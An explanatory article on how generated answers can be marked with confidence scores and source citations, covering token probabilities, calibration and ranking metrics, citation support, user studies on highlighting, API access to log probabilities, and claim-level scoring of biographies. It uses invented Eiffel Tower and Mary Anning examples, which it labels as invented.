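# Marking generated text with confidence and sources: uncertain phrases, cited claims and what readers do with them

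## What it means to mark a generated answer with confidence and sources

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent answers to almost any question, but a typical answer mixes correct and mistaken statements in the same even tone. Developers' two main remedies are to mark parts of the answer with a visible estimate of reliability, such as a colour, an underline or a percentage, and to link statements to web pages and documents where readers can check them. Both are easy to misread. They give readers different information, and neither establishes whether a statement is true.

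Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a few facts about the Eiffel Tower and gets this (invented) reply:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. Gustave Eiffel drew the first design himself. Workers joined its iron parts with about 2.5 million rivets. Today the tower is 330 metres tall.

The reply makes four claims, a claim being one statement that a reader can check alone and that is either right or wrong. Three are right. The one about the design is wrong: Maurice Koechlin and Émile Nouguier, two engineers in Eiffel's company, drew the first design. Nothing in the plain text gives the error away. Here is the same reply with confidence marks:

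> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 (97%). Gustave Eiffel drew the first design himself (93%). Workers joined its iron parts with about 2.5 million rivets (55%). Today the tower is 330 metres tall (96%).

And here it is with citations:

| Claim | Page behind the link | What the page contains |
|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1889 | A hotel's page on local sights | Ticket prices, no dates |
| Eiffel drew the first design | A souvenir shop's history page | The same claim, stated outright |
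| About 2.5 million rivets | The tower operator's fact sheet | The same figure |
| 330 metres tall | No link | – |

Whether the model gives a claim a low score, whether the claim is false, and whether the linked page supports it are three separate questions. The design claim is false despite its mark of 93%, and its citation is accurate because the souvenir shop's page does contain the claim. The rivet claim is true but has a low score. The opening date is true and has a high mark, but the linked page never mentions it.

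### Where confidence scores come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Autoregressive text generation*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, describes one step of the process. The model takes in the question and the answer so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts those scores into probabilities and picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a stop signal or the answer reaches a length limit.

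The token probability is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, given the text before it. After "The Eiffel Tower opened in", a model might give 0.96 to "1889", 0.02 to "1887" and the remaining 0.02 to thousands of other tokens. If it writes "1889", the token probability is 0.96. Because this probability depends on the preceding text, it can be high even when a claim is false. After "Gustave Eiffel drew the first", "design" is a very likely next word whether or not Eiffel drew anything. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that, for this reason, an incorrect claim early in an answer can lead to more incorrect claims.

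Programmers usually receive these probabilities as logarithms, where 0 means 100% and more negative numbers mean less likely tokens. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra into a news category. "Art" gets a log probability of about −0.028, or 97.23%, and "Sports" gets 1.39%. The guide cautions that such a figure measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct, and the same caution applies to every number in this field.

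To score a longer stretch of text, one multiplies. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define the probability of a text of $T$ tokens as the product of its token probabilities:

$$P_{\text{text}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of the first token, $p_2$ that of the second, and so on. Ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, and twenty multiply to 0.36, so a long statement looks doubtful simply because it is long. A common correction takes the $T$-th root of the product, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which brings both back to 0.95.

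Differences in wording distort a model's apparent confidence more than differences in length do. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) describes a hypothetical medical model that gives 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". Neither probability looks high enough to rely on, but the phrases mean the same thing in that setting, and their shared meaning has a probability of 0.60. Rephrasing the prompt might change the split to 0.20 and 0.40 without changing the sum. The 55% on the rivets could have arisen this way, with much of the remaining probability on "2,500,000" or "two and a half million". *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model is certain that the capital of France is Paris but still appears unsure because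 it has many ways to phrase the answer.

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates the uncertainty in a token probability into three kinds: which claim to make next, how to word it, and which fact to state. A raw token probability combines all three, but only uncertainty about the fact bears on whether the answer is right.

Developers who reach a model over the internet can't always get token probabilities. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message saying they are unavailable for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers can instead use the text alone, either by asking the model to state a percentage or by having it answer the same question several times and measuring how far the answers agree. These methods measure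 different things, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model's token probabilities can be sound while its stated percentages are poor, or the reverse.

### Word, phrase, claim or whole answer

A confidence score can attach to a single token, to a phrase such as a name or a date, to a claim, or to the whole answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) describe how to turn token probabilities into coloured words. If the model wrote "uncertainty" as the tokens "un", "certain" and "ty", they average the three log probabilities, convert the average back to a probability, and subtract that from 1. They shade the word's background a darker red the higher the result. The method takes little compute, but it will also redden words like "joined", where the model had several good verbs to choose from and none would have made the sentence false.

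The simplest score for a phrase or a claim is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Marking claims suits readers best in principle, since a claim is the smallest thing that can be true or false, but most real prose is harder to split into claims than the Eiffel Tower reply.

A score for the whole answer can come from asking the model directly or from combining smaller scores. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the second method as a pipeline that splits the answer into sentences or claims, scores each one, and merges the scores. Averaging the four marks on the Eiffel Tower reply gives 85%, which estimates the share of claims that are right. Multiplying them, which treats the claims as independent, gives 48%, which estimates the chance that every claim is right. A reader who sees one percentage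 at the top of an answer can't tell which of these was meant, or which sentence lowered it.

### Calibration: whether 90% means 90%

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that are right. If 90 of 100 claims marked 90% are right, the marks are calibrated at that level. If only 78 are right, the marks are overconfident by 12 points.

Calibration is a property of a large set of claims, not of a single claim. If 93% marks are well calibrated, about seven in every hundred claims that carry them will be wrong, so the false claim about the tower's design does not show that its mark was miscalibrated. To find that out, one would have to check many claims marked 93%.

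The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ claims into $M$ bins by confidence (0.9 to 1.0, 0.8 to 0.9 and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of claims in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average confidence. If we add another 100 claims marked 60% to the 100 above, and 50 of the new ones are right, the gaps are 0.12 and 0.10. The bins are the same size, so the ECE is the simple average of the gaps, 0.11, where 0 would be perfect calibration.

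ECE has known weaknesses. Its value depends on the choice of bins, and a system can bring it close to zero by giving every claim a score equal to the system's overall accuracy. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every claim and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reader find the errors.

The Brier score is harder to satisfy. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one:

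$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. In the Eiffel Tower reply, the false claim marked with high confidence contributes 0.93², or 0.86, the true claim marked as unsure contributes 0.45², or 0.20, and the other two claims add almost nothing. The average is 0.27. Marking all four claims at 75% would have scored 0.19, so on this reply the varied marks did worse than a uniform one.

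### Discrimination: whether the errors sink to the bottom

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right claims above wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves. Its standard measure has the unlovely name of area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, AUROC for short. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. In symbols,

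$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(\hat{s}(x^{+}) > \hat{s}(x^{-})\bigr),$$

with $\hat{s}$ the confidence score, $x^{+}$ a right answer and $x^{-}$ a wrong one. Ties count as half a win. A value of 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. The Eiffel Tower reply allows three such bets, one for each true claim against the false one. The opening date and the height win (97% and 96% against 93%) and the rivets lose, which makes 0.67.

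A score can do very well on this test with numbers that mean nothing. Imagine 200 claims, half of them right, and two ways of scoring them:

| Scoring | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for every right claim, 0.75 for every wrong one | 0.40 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 for every claim | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The scores in the top row rank the claims perfectly, even though every claim marked 75% is false. Those in the bottom row are perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors.

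One of the two faults is easier to fix than the other. Vashurin and colleagues describe how to correct bad numbers by collecting a separate set of answers of known quality, grouping them by raw score, and showing users each group's average quality instead of the raw score. In the top row, this would change 0.95 to 1 and 0.75 to 0. No correction of this kind can fix the bottom row, because its scores contain no information about which claims are wrong.

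Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC, which measures ranking, as less useful than calibration once people are using a system. That seems right for an interface that prints percentages, but one that only underlines the least certain tenth of an answer needs a good ranking far more than it needs calibrated scores.

### Sources and support

Most systems that cite sources rely on retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents or the web and gives the model the results to write from. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, point out that retrieval does not by itself produce citations; developers have to add a mechanism that ties statements to documents. Some systems instead look for sources after the model has written its answer. Citation faithfulness concerns whether the model drew a claim from the cited page or attached the page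 afterwards, which a reader can't tell by looking at the page.

Google's documentation for its Gemini models shows how a programmer sees the links between an answer and its sources. When asked who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, the system returns its answer with a list of web pages and a record of which characters of the answer go with which page. Characters 0 to 85, on Spain's victory, are linked to one page, and the next stretch is linked to two. Links can be coarser or finer than this, and a link to a whole document leaves the reader much more work than a link to a single sentence.

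A source supports a claim when a reader of the source would accept that it states the claim. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by putting "According to this page" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. The test allows small steps of reasoning, so a page that says George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, even though the page never gives his age. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the test and treat the quality of the source as a separate matter. "According to the souvenir shop's page, Gustave Eiffel drew the first design himself" therefore passes if the page says he did, whether or not it is true.

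*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations support a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. In the Eiffel Tower reply, that is two of four claims, those about the design and the rivets, or 50%. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims. In the same reply, that is two of three, or 67%, because the hotel's page supports nothing. A system needs to do well on both measures, since citing every page on the internet after every sentence would give high recall but very low precision.

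Partial support complicates the counting. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence crediting cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, with one page behind each half. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of citations, $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their statement, and $T_{ps}$ is the number that partly support a statement that is fully supported only by its citations together. Neither measure depends on whether the statements are true, so an answer copied faithfully from four inaccurate pages, with a link to each, would score 100% on both.

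### What the reader does with it

Confidence marks and source links are meant to change what people accept. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is what a person does with its advice. The distinction matters in practice because someone may distrust a chatbot and still use its answer.

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, as when the reader sees 93% confidence and repeats the false claim that Eiffel drew the first design. Underreliance is rejecting AI output that is right, as when the reader sees 55% and deletes the correct claim about the rivets. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output, which in this example means keeping three claims and dropping the one about the design.

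Counting how often people agree with a system doesn't measure this. A reader who believes everything in the Eiffel Tower reply is right on three of the four claims without having judged any of them. A more careful reader, who takes the marks at face value and rejects any claim marked below 60%, is right on only two. Opening the links would lead that reader to accept the rivet figure, since the operator's fact sheet confirms it. The links would also appear to confirm the false claim about the design, unless the reader questioned whether a souvenir shop is a reliable source on engineering history.

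## Colouring words by their probability: a coding tool and a car search

The easiest confidence mark to build is a colour for each word based on its token probability, which the model already computes. Years ago, OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out its models, had an option to highlight tokens with high or low probability. In Calvin Data Science's *Exploring Language Models*, a university exercise from that period, students have a model write a joke, click on its tokens and check that their log probabilities add up to the total for the phrase. Microsoft's scripting tool GenAIScript colours a model's output from blue for likely tokens to red for unlikely ones. Its documentation demonstrates this on a poem about moonlight, where an unlikely word isn't really an error.

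Two experiments from 2023 tested whether such colours help people find mistakes. Their models are long out of date, but the experiments are still useful because they showed people the same signal and got different results. The colours did not help programmers, but people comparing cars made the right choice about twice as often with the colours as without them.

### Thirty programmers and three flawed programs

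In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers at a large American technology company three short Python exercises. Each exercise came with a ready-made solution from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the programmers had ten minutes per exercise to get the solution working.

The researchers had picked solutions that were useful but flawed. One program converted numbers to base 7 but added a stray "0" to every result. Another, for finding the most common word in a paragraph, had two small mistakes. The third tested whether a number has any prime factors besides 2, 3 and 5. Its logic was mostly sound, but much of its syntax was not Python.

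Every programmer did one exercise with plain code, one with highlights on low-probability tokens, and one with highlights on tokens that other programmers had tended to edit. To find these, the researchers had asked nine programmers to repair the same solutions beforehand, with six working on each exercise, and had marked every token that at least four of the six changed. They then set the low-probability cut-off at 0.694 so that both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of code (205 and 203 characters).

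| | Plain code | Low-probability tokens highlighted | Often-edited tokens highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Programmers who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Share of the same tokens changed by programmers with plain code | – | 23% | 47% |

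Highlighting low-probability tokens did not measurably help programmers. They took slightly longer and passed fewer tests than with plain code, though both differences could easily be chance. With the edit-based highlights, they finished about a minute sooner than with the low-probability ones, a statistically significant difference. They also finished sooner than with plain code, but that difference was only marginally significant. None of the differences in tests passed were significant, although with 30 people the study could have missed a fairly large effect.

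The ten-minute limit makes the times hard to interpret. An average of 9.3 minutes mostly reflects how many people ran out of time, and the real differences in time were probably larger. The share of tests passed is also largely a measure of speed, because on two of the three exercises everyone who finished in time passed every test.

The last two rows of the table separate the effect of the colour from the choice of tokens. Programmers with plain code changed 47% of the often-edited tokens, and highlighting those tokens raised the figure to 65%. For low-probability tokens, highlighting raised it only from 23% to 26%. Programmers evidently looked at these tokens, mostly found nothing wrong and left them alone, rather than editing whatever was coloured. One programmer remembered a highlight every two or three lines and said, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

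The edit-based highlights are not yet a practical alternative, because their source, which Vasconcelos and colleagues call an "edit model", is essentially a record of the edits six people made to the same code. A working tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has repaired yet, perhaps by learning from the logs of commercial coding assistants. The researchers describe their version as a best case. They also point out that a tool trained on people's edits would miss the mistakes people tend to overlook, which are the ones programmers most need help finding.

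### A function name with nothing wrong with it

The paper opens with an example of how low probability can mislead. A model writes a short function, and the function's name is highlighted even though the name is fine. Further down, the code has "1" where it needs "-1", but that token isn't highlighted.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the model gives the name it writes a probability of 0.40, equally good names a total of 0.55, and bad names the remaining 0.05. The name falls below the cut-off and gets a highlight, even though the chance of a bad name was only one in twenty. On the faulty line, the model gives the wrong number, "1", a probability of 0.90 and "-1" most of the rest. The wrong number gets no highlight because it is well above the cut-off.

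One can split the token probability into two factors:

$$p_{\text{token}} = \Pr(\text{content}) \times \Pr(\text{wording} \mid \text{content})$$

The first factor, content, is the total probability of all the tokens that would have served the same purpose. The second, wording, is the written token's share of that total. For the function name, the factors are 0.95 and about 0.42. For the number, the content factor is about 0.90 and the wording factor is close to 1, because there is practically one way to write "1". The colour depends only on the product, which is about 0.40 for the name and 0.90 for the number, so the tool highlights the suitable name but not the wrong number.

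In the three exercises, the low-probability highlights tended to fall where a programmer has a choice. They marked the start of a new class, test or loop, the return of a value, comparison operators such as "<=", and the names of new variables. In the base-7 program they fell on the correct words "class", "if", "else" and "return", but not on the stray "0".

The prime-factor exercise shows the reverse error. The tests required a function named "isUgly", but Codex wrote "is_ugly". The wrong name got no highlight, although the correct word "def" just before it did. Names with underscores are normal Python style, which may be why the model gave this one a high probability. The highlights also missed the word "end", which closes a block of code in Ruby, another programming language, but not in Python. The program was in effect written in Ruby. A token's probability measures how well it fits the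 text before it, so "end" was to be expected after several lines of Ruby.

Neither kind of highlight can mark missing code. The base-7 program also failed to handle one special case, which the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw edit-based highlights on this exercise handed in code with that gap, as did three of the ten who saw low-probability highlights and two of the eleven who saw plain code. The three with edit-based highlights handed it in sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for those with low-probability highlights and 7.5 for those with plain code. These numbers are very small, but several participants said in interviews that they took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was right. The researchers worry that highlights may shift people's overreliance from the code to the colours.

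When interviewed about other designs, programmers generally disliked a single score for the whole program, which didn't help them find the error, and almost all of them rejected exact percentages on individual tokens. Many liked shading in several strengths. A common complaint, even about the edit-based highlights, was that a colour doesn't show what is wrong or whether to delete something or add to it.

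### Red numbers in a car search

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had people imagine that they ran a delivery service and needed to choose between two sport utility vehicles. The better one was whichever had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people looked up the measurements with either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

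The two groups did about equally well on routine comparisons, and the AI group took half the time. The researchers also included a comparison that the AI tool tended to get wrong because it reported the cargo space of a Toyota 4Runner with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that question, 93% of the search-engine group chose the right car, compared with 47% of the AI group. Nobody who saw the wrong figure searched again, even though it was implausibly small for such a large car. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

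The second experiment tested whether colours would make people more careful. All 120 participants used an AI search tool, this time built on the older GPT-3 because GPT-3.5 did not supply token probabilities. One group saw answers without colours. A second saw measurements in red if their token probability was 50% or less and in green if it was higher. A third saw only the red colouring, with all other measurements left plain.

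The software coloured only measurements, and it based each colour on the probability of a single token, such as "47" in "47.2" or "248" in "0.248". If the model had split nearly all its probability between 47.2 and 47.3, the number would therefore still have been green. This is sensible, because the difference would rarely change anyone's choice of car.

All three groups did well on the first two comparisons. On the third, where the tool's first answer was usually wrong, the results were very different:

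| Display | Chose the right car |
|---|---|
| No colours | 26% |
| Red and green | 58% |
| Red only | 53% |

Both coloured displays beat the plain one by a statistically significant margin. With roughly 40 people in each group, the five-point difference between the two colour schemes is weak evidence that either is better.

The colours worked by getting people to search again. Among participants who had asked for the whole comparison at once, 2 of 19 with plain answers asked a meaningful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 2 of 19 when it was wrong. With colours, 5 of 24 followed up on a right answer and 15 of 31 on a wrong one. The red numbers therefore prompted a few unnecessary checks and many useful ones. People with colours also took longer on the third comparison, making 3.0 to 3.6 searches on average, against 2.2 without colours.

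These results depend on how the experimenters set up the tool. For every search except the first one in the third comparison, they gave GPT-3 the true measurements in hidden instructions, and the model mostly repeated them with high probability. In that first search, the model had no measurements to copy and often gave wrong figures with low probability, which appeared in red. The experimenters had thus arranged for errors to coincide with low probabilities, and for a second search to help, since the model had the true figures again by then.

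The experiment is therefore good evidence that many people heed warnings when the warnings are mostly right and checking is easy. Even then, more than 40% of those who saw the colours picked the wrong car. The experiment is much weaker evidence about token probabilities, because it doesn't show how many of a model's errors would be marked red without such help. A seats-up figure could well be green in ordinary use, since car makers publish that number too and it may have appeared often in the model's training data.

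Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting*, an entry in the company's library of design examples, presents the car search as a way to reduce overreliance. It adds that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them with a system's actual users.

### Why the colours helped only the car buyers

A low token probability is a useful warning only if it reflects uncertainty about the content and if the model's errors tend to have low probabilities. Measurements mostly meet the first condition. If someone asks for a particular car's cargo space in cubic feet with the seats folded, there is one right figure and few ways to write it, so a low probability mostly reflects uncertainty about the figure. Programs and ordinary prose can be written in many ways, so a tool that colours every improbable token in them will mostly colour choices of expression.

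The first condition can hold without the second. The stray "0" in the base-7 program was also a digit, with no other way to write it, but the low-probability highlighting did not mark it because Codex had given it a high probability. In the car search, the errors had low probabilities by design.

Wording is probably the main reason for the opposite results, but other differences between the experiments may have contributed. A car buyer who saw a red number knew to ask again, and asking again worked. A programmer who saw a coloured "return" first had to work out whether anything was wrong. The car buyers also saw a few coloured numbers in a short answer, while the programmers had highlights scattered through their code.

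A designer who wants to use raw token probabilities can at least choose what to colour, as the car study did. ELI5's *Visualize Token Probabilities and Model Confidence in LLM Predictions*, a tutorial for an open-source tool that colours tokens by probability, uses a model to extract a product's properties from its description. This task suits the method far better than writing a poem does, because a product's material or colour is usually either right or wrong. For free-flowing text, researchers have developed methods that correct for wording, which the next section describes. In 2026, other researchers tested word-level marks again, on readers with medical questions.

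### What later training does to the probabilities

A language model's token probabilities also depend on how its developers trained it. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The training software scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the model is choosing between two figures, and in passages like this one the first figure follows 70% of the time and the second 30%. If the model gives the first figure probability $p$, its average score is

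$$0.7 \ln p + 0.3 \ln(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 0.7$. Pretraining therefore pushes the probability towards the actual frequency. That is the frequency in the training text, so a widespread misconception will still get a high probability.

Later training has a different aim. Developers have people or automatic checks grade the model's answers, and they adjust the model to produce more of the answers that earn good grades. Suppose the first figure earns a point 70% of the time and the second 30%. The average reward is now

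$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The model earns most by giving the first figure every time, with near-certainty, although that figure is wrong in three cases out of ten. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which limits the effect without removing it.

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, but that the match was much worse after later training. Spatharioti and colleagues cite that report when they caution that token probabilities may not be calibrated.

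If later training raises all the probabilities, a tool that colours everything below 50% will miss more errors than before. A developer can correct for that unless right and wrong figures have all ended up at 99%.

### What hidden reasoning does to them

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users usually see little or none of it. Each token probability in the final answer depends on all the text before it, including this reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the cargo space is 90 cubic feet", the model will write "90" in its answer with a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

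The model's overall probability of giving an answer is an average over all the chains of reasoning it might have written:

$$\Pr(\text{answer}) = \sum_{r} \Pr(r)\,\Pr(\text{answer} \mid r)$$

Here $r$ is one possible chain of reasoning. Suppose the model reaches 90 cubic feet six times out of ten and 47 the other four. Its real uncertainty is a 60–40 split. But the probability shown with each answer is only $\Pr(\text{answer} \mid r)$ for the chain the model wrote, so a reader would see 99% beside "90" one time and 99% beside "47" another, and the car search would have coloured both numbers green.

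The doubt now lies in earlier tokens, where the reasoning could have taken a different turn. Users mostly can't see those tokens, and many of them are also choices of wording. A developer can still estimate how the answers split by asking the same question many times and counting each answer, but this takes many times the computation.

### Who still provides token probabilities

The car researchers had to use an older model to get token probabilities in 2023, and access to them has remained inconsistent. OpenAI's playground no longer shows them, according to Zero To Mastery's *Word Guessing Machines?*, a note to students on an online course. It matters more whether companies supply the probabilities to developers who want to build their own displays.

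OpenAI supplies token probabilities only when a model answers without reasoning first. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer who had lost access to them by moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini asked for another way to score confidence. OpenAI later added a setting that turns reasoning off in newer models. According to its guide *Using GPT-5.2*, that model supplies token probabilities when reasoning is set to "none" and returns an error otherwise. But in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer who tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 could get the probability of the token the model wrote, but got a server error when requesting two or more alternatives to it.

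OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* keeps the rule that developers can get token probabilities only with reasoning set to "none". This now excludes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are among the company's strongest models, because they don't have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but a developer who wants to colour words with one of them has to give up reasoning, and probably some accuracy.

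Google introduced token probabilities for its Gemini models and withdrew them from newer ones within about a year. Dong (2025) announced the feature in July 2025 in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Developers working with early versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro later reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests which had worked the day before now failed. J_Kvt asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a fault, and was told that it was intended and that the Gemini 3 models no longer return these numbers. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

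Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's service. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, it ignores requests for token probabilities from such software and always leaves the field for them in the response empty.

The Chinese company DeepSeek appears to be more open. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* lists several settings that have no effect while its V4 models reason, and token probabilities are not among them. APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, lists token probabilities as working for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model. Developers who run one on their own machines don't depend on such company decisions, because their software computes the probability of every token the model writes, including those in its reasoning.

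## Scoring each claim in a generated biography

Raw token probabilities are a poor guide to errors in ordinary prose because they mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score whole claims, usually testing them on short biographies. Biographies are useful for this because they consist mostly of names, dates, places and jobs, which are either right or wrong, and because researchers can pick people who range from world-famous to almost unknown.

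Here is a short (invented) biography from a chatbot:

> Mary Anning was a fossil collector from Lyme Regis. As a child she found the skull of an ichthyosaur. She uncovered the first complete plesiosaur in 1828. She died in 1847.

The biography makes a mistake about each of two marine reptiles, the ichthyosaur and the plesiosaur. Anning's brother Joseph found the ichthyosaur's skull, and she later found the rest of the skeleton. She uncovered the plesiosaur in 1823, and her big find of 1828 was a pterosaur, a flying reptile.

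### Splitting the text into claims

A language model usually does the splitting, with instructions to list each fact as a statement that makes sense alone. This biography gives six claims:

| Claim | Right? |
|---|---|
| Mary Anning was a fossil collector. | Yes |
| Mary Anning came from Lyme Regis. | Yes |
| As a child, Mary Anning found the skull of an ichthyosaur. | No |
| Mary Anning uncovered the first complete plesiosaur. | Yes |
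| Mary Anning uncovered the first complete plesiosaur in 1828. | No |
| Mary Anning died in 1847. | Yes |

Four of the six are right, or 67%. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this share into a standard measure, with Wikipedia as the judge of what is right:

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{claims that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the text}}$$

They had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check the results. The version of ChatGPT they tested scored 58%. Its score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and all three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography. The systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the same kind of biography to test confidence scores.

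The study also showed why a sentence is too large a unit to score. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single mark on one of those must be partly wrong. In a 2026 comparison of many scoring methods, Bouchard and colleagues found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

FActScore ignores what a text leaves out, so the single sentence "Mary Anning was a fossil collector" would score 100%. It also gives every claim equal weight, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, describes as a basic assumption of the method. A model can therefore raise its score by padding a biography with safe facts.

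Splitting a biography into claims can lose context. If the model shortened the fifth claim to "Mary Anning uncovered a fossil in 1828", the claim would become true, because she found a pterosaur that year. This problem seems manageable for short, simple biographies. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had GPT-4 split 21 biographies into 150 claims and found nothing to correct.

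Claims that depend on one another are harder to score. Suppose the biography had added that Anning was twelve when she found the skull. She never found it, so there is no correct age to check against. Min and colleagues' annotators labelled such claims "irrelevant", and claims with that label made up 14% of those generated by InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A method that scores every claim separately could give the age a high score, and the reader would see a confident detail about something that didn't happen. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues leave dependent claims to future work in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*.

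### Comparing each word with its alternatives

Claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, is a way to remove doubt about wording from token probabilities. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues introduced it in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*. For each word the model wrote, the method takes the ten most probable words for that position and substitutes them one at a time. A second, much smaller model then judges whether the new version keeps the original meaning, contradicts it, or does neither. The word's score is

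$$\mathrm{CCP}(w) = \frac{P_{\text{same}}}{P_{\text{same}} + P_{\text{contradict}}}$$

where $P_{\text{same}}$ is the total probability of the words that keep the meaning, including the word itself, and $P_{\text{contradict}}$ is the total for those that contradict it. Words that do neither drop out of the calculation.

Take two words from the sentence about the plesiosaur, with invented probabilities:

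| Word written | Keep the meaning | Contradict it | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "uncovered" (0.30) | "found" (0.35), "discovered" (0.25) | – | "sold" (0.06), "was" (0.04) |
| "1828" (0.30) | – | "1823" (0.20), "1824" (0.10) | "Dorset" (0.25), "the" (0.15) |

Both words have a probability of 0.30, so a tool that colours words by raw probability would give them the same colour. For "uncovered", CCP is 0.90/0.90, or 1, because every competing word either means the same or starts a different statement. For "1828", it is 0.30/0.60, or 0.50. The 0.60 excludes words that would have started a statement about where Anning found the plesiosaur, since they have no bearing on whether the year is right.

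A claim's confidence score is the product of its words' scores, with small words such as "the" and "in" always counting as 1. If "complete" scores 0.96, the year 1828 scores 0.50, and every other word scores 1, the claim scores 0.96 × 0.50, or 0.48.

To do this, the software has to find each claim's words in the original text. It can't always find them, because the splitting model may rephrase the text. For Vicuna 13b, one of the models in the study, about 5% of claims had no proper match, and the researchers left them out.

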